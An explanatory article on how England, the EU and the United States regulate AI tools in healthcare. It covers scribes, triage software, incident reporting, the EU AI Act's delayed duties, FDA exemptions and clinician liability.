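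The Commission recommends clearer and, where appropriate, standardised incident reporting. It also recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA. Many clinicians do not know that the scheme covers AI devices, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. Under the Commission's recommendations, the public could also search for safety information on a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. This would be a considerable change for the MHRA, which refused to release its correspondence about Babylon.

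### Who would be responsible for what

The Commission proposes what it calls a shared-responsibility model, in which contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would state which risk controls each side must supply. A contract could settle, before any incident, who is responsible once a hospital changes the settings. Providers would have to train their staff. The Department of Health and Social Care would produce a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready for a product, and would bring health organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. According to HTN, the Commission hopes frontline staff will not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

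The design of the product also affects what can reasonably be expected of staff. In the invented case of the torn aorta, the screen made it easier to accept the suggested level than to change it. Human factors guidance covers such design choices because it concerns how people use a product under ordinary working conditions. HSSIB highlights such guidance for manufacturers in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption* (2026). The MHRA now plans to write guidance on usability and human factors. It would help if the MHRA used that guidance to ask manufacturers to test whether users notice wrong outputs, since a test of whether they find the screen easy to use would not reveal this.

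The Commission also recommends fines for manufacturers that break the law. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon explained the need for closer control by saying that AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift" after authorisation. Some products do change in this way, but many models stay fixed between updates. A fixed model can still perform worse over time because the patients change or staff start recording information differently.

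### Reactions and the government's response

Most published reactions were favourable. The Royal College of Radiologists particularly welcomed the support for monitoring devices once they are in use. The industry body techUK, in *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, said the proposals matched much of what it had asked for, including lighter oversight of low-risk tools. Many of the other supportive comments appeared in the MHRA's own press release, which was unlikely to include critical ones. Still, HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the earlier call for evidence disagreed that the existing framework ensures adequate safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more surveillance of products after they reach the market.

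The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance changed no law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) sets out the first deadlines:

- by December 2026, draft guidance on predetermined change control plans
- by spring 2027, a consultation on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it
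- by spring 2027, a detailed plan with responsibilities and dates for the rest

The MHRA has committed only to exploring staged authorisation, but it has opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches on real products. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on surveillance after products reach the market. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) describes a bill before Parliament that would let ministers create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on outside approval bodies. Later regulations would set out the details.

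Acceptance may not lead to action. NHS England had no funding even for the evaluation of online consultation tools that HSSIB recommended, and monitoring every AI device throughout its life would cost far more.

### When an AI scribe is a medical device

Under UK law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. In 2025, NHS England said in its guidance on ambient scribes that a product using generative AI to summarise a consultation would probably qualify. The MHRA has since taken a narrower view in its own guidance.

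| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No |
| Summarises it or drafts a letter | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review | No |
| Suggests a diagnosis, a treatment or how urgently the patient needs care | Probably, because the purpose is medical |

The first three rows follow the MHRA guidance that HTN quotes, which applies to products intended solely for those tasks. The last row uses the general definition.

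The MHRA's position leaves most documented scribe errors outside device regulation. It is a reasonable reading of the definition, since a typist who produces the same letter isn't diagnosing anyone. But if a scribe that only drafts notes writes "no masses found" when nobody examined the patient, its manufacturer has no duty under device law to report the error to the MHRA, even if a later doctor relies on the note and misses a cancer. The tool that recorded a healthy Londoner as diabetic summarised documents and suggested codes, so it would probably fall outside device regulation too.

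NHS England's general requirements for health software still apply. One national safety standard, DCB0129, requires the manufacturer to identify the ways its product could harm patients and document how it has reduced those risks. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to do the same for its own use of the product and to have a named clinician with safety training approve the result. NHS England also expects a check of data protection and security, and expects clinicians to review the output before it enters the record.

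These duties are sensible, but they apply mostly before a product goes live, and HSSIB has found that national bodies do not adequately check whether organisations comply. The MHRA told users of unregulated scribes to consider carefully what they need for safe deployment. A hospital with a good clinical safety team can do that, but a small general practice will find it much harder to judge the quality of a manufacturer's evidence.

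The Commission has suggested regulating by function. According to techUK, the MHRA would then oversee the medical functions of a product such as a scribe, but not its other functions. A company that added a diagnosis-suggestion feature to its scribe would need approval for that feature. Omissions from the scribe's ordinary summaries would still be outside the MHRA's oversight, unless the new definition treats summarising as a medical function.

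### The EU AI Act and emergency triage

An annex to the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. An AI tool that ranks patients in an emergency department is therefore high-risk however its manufacturer describes it, even if it only orders a queue. A form for routine requests to a general practice fits this category less clearly, though it may be high-risk as a medical device.

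The Act puts separate duties on the provider, usually the manufacturer, and on the deployer, here the hospital.

The Act requires the provider to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It specifically says they must stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, given how many errors physicians missed in the MedStar simulation. A hospital could also formally meet the requirement with just a training slide and an override button.

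The requirement to keep logs is more useful to an investigator. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. In the invented hospital, the logs would have disappeared after 30 days. But the Act doesn't list some records an investigator would want, such as a copy of the nurse's screen.

The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people and monitor how the tool works. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the national authority. It must also inform them without delay when it identifies a serious incident. The provider must then report to the authority within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. This duty begins only when the provider establishes that the tool caused the incident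 or is reasonably likely to have caused it, so a provider that doesn't investigate closely may never be required to report.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July.

| Why the tool is high-risk | Duties apply from |
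|---|---|
| Its use is on the Act's list, which includes emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a medical device that needs outside assessment before sale | 2 August 2028 |

Many emergency triage tools fit both rows. The later date is more likely to apply to a tool that is also a medical device because, according to the Act's preamble, the list of uses covers stand-alone systems that are not regulated products. But the list itself does not exempt medical devices, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date, December 2027. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk systems, which could settle the matter. Arnold & Porter report that the trade association MedTech Europe is worried about legal uncertainty for devices that combine rules with AI, which include much triage software.

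The EU's medical device rules, which already apply, also require manufacturers to report serious incidents to the national device authority on much the same timetable. To avoid two reports on one injury, the AI Act limits incident reports for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. A manufacturer would therefore report a missed heart attack to the device authority, but if a tool systematically gave women lower urgency ratings, the manufacturer might have to report that under the AI Act as well.

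### American software that needs no FDA review

In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016. Software escapes FDA review if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and test results.
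3. It supports a health professional's decision about a patient and does not replace that decision.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software.

The brain-scan tools fail the first condition. A symptom checker for patients fails the third, although the FDA has separate, lenient policies for many consumer products. A tool that suggests an urgency level to a triage nurse is harder to classify. It comes closer to the exemption if it shows the findings and the guideline behind its suggestion, because the nurse can't review a suggestion that says only "level 4".

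The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It had previously held that software giving a single recommendation did not qualify for exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Time pressure still counts against exemption, because a clinician who must decide quickly may not have time to review the recommendation. That should keep many emergency alerts under FDA oversight, but the manufacturer first judges whether its own product is exempt.

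A second change would reduce what clinicians can find out about the AI in their record systems. Since 2025, certified health record software has had to give users information about the predictive tools supplied with it, including what data the developer trained them on and how well they performed in tests. In December 2025, the federal office for health information technology proposed removing this requirement, often called the model card rule, as part of a wider reduction in regulation. Developers had complained about the cost, and not all hospitals used the information. But the exemption from FDA review depends on the idea that clinicians can judge a recommendation for themselves. The model card is one of the few places where they could learn whether the developer tested the tool on patients like theirs.

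The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. The two groups advise hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor its quality after installation, train staff, and report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation, but a lawyer for an injured patient could cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

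### One missed heart attack under three sets of rules

Suppose a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. An AI triage tool suggests a low urgency level, and the nurse accepts it. Three hours later, an electrocardiogram shows a heart attack. She survives with permanent heart damage. The hospital suspects the tool was at fault. The tool is a medical device in all three places.

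| | England | EU country | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer must report to | MHRA | National device authority | FDA |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Hospital's part | Records it in the NHS incident system; staff may also send a Yellow Card | Tells the manufacturer and, once the AI Act's duties apply, the authority | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days |
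| Who can order the product changed or withdrawn | MHRA | National authority | FDA |

In England and the EU, the reporting deadline falls to 10 days if the patient's health deteriorated seriously and unexpectedly. If she had died, the American hospital would have had to report to the FDA as well as to the manufacturer. The Care Quality Commission also regulates English hospitals. It can require them to change unsafe triage but cannot order a manufacturer to alter its software.

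The rules in England, the United States and the EU differ most when the triage tool is not a medical device. The manufacturer would then have no duty to tell the MHRA in England or the FDA in the United States. In the United States, the case would reach an outside body only if the hospital chose to share it. In the EU, emergency triage software will be high-risk whether or not it is a device, so the manufacturer will have to report from December 2027.

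Everything in the table depends on the hospital first suspecting the tool. Jaw pain and nausea are well-known but easily missed signs of a heart problem in women, so a reviewer might reasonably conclude that the nurse made an ordinary mistake. In the United States, no report would then reach MAUDE. The regulator is also slower to act than the hospital, which could tell nurses that evening to ignore the tool for patients who might have a heart problem. A regulator would first need evidence from more than one patient.

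### The dispute over liability

The woman may also want compensation for the missed heart attack. According to Browne Jacobson, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers led by one of England's most senior judges, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. She would therefore have to claim against a person or an organisation.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, fears that clinicians will be blamed for faults they cannot see. The nurse or doctor is the last person involved in the decision and is easy to identify, while proving that a model was defective takes expert evidence and access to the manufacturer's records. Lawton and colleagues made a similar argument in a 2024 article, calling clinicians potential "liability sinks" for AI. The labels on many products add to the problem by instructing clinicians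 to check everything. The FDA gave the same instruction in its 2022 letter on stroke software. It is good medical advice, but manufacturers can also use it to defend themselves against claims.

In the NHS, a patient normally sues the hospital, and NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, deals with the claim. This limits the financial risk to individual staff. NHS Resolution published guidance on AI alongside the Commission's report. According to Mondaq, the guidance explains how the existing schemes and the ordinary principles of negligence apply. But indemnity doesn't protect a doctor from a disciplinary hearing or an investigation by a professional regulator, and doctors in private practice need their own cover.

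There are still good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. The nurse, unlike the tool, can see that the woman is grey and sweating. She can also ask another question or order an electrocardiogram. If accepting the tool's suggestion automatically excused her, she would have less reason to do either, and it would be safest for her career to agree with the software even when she doubted it. Patient Safety Learning notes that clinicians who responded to the Commission's call for evidence wanted to keep clinical accountability. Patients in the Commission's research treated human oversight as a condition of using AI.

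The weakness of this argument is that responsibility doesn't make people better at noticing errors. If three-quarters of competent doctors miss an error, as happened with the child's ketoacidosis in the MedStar simulation, punishing the one whose patient came to harm will do little to protect the next patient. English negligence law partly accounts for this by comparing a clinician with a reasonably competent colleague, but courts have hardly begun to decide how such a colleague would respond to an AI's suggestion.

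It is fairer to judge clinicians by what they could have known at the time. If the nurse saw the sweating and left the suggested level unchanged, it is reasonable to ask her why, because she had information the tool lacked. If a scan moved down the worklist because the software had missed a bleed, the radiologist could not have known until they opened it. If the hospital chose to have the suggested level already selected, it is responsible for the consequences of that choice.

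The Commission's proposals would help to separate these cases, but a contract between a manufacturer and a hospital mainly settles which of the two pays. The clinician doesn't sign it and may never see it. The law on manufacturers' liability is also changing faster in the EU than in the UK. A new EU directive on defective products expressly covers software and makes it easier for claimants to obtain evidence. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. UK product liability law dates from 1987, and it remains unclear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. If it doesn't, an English patient who cannot show that anyone was careless may have no claim against the manufacturer.
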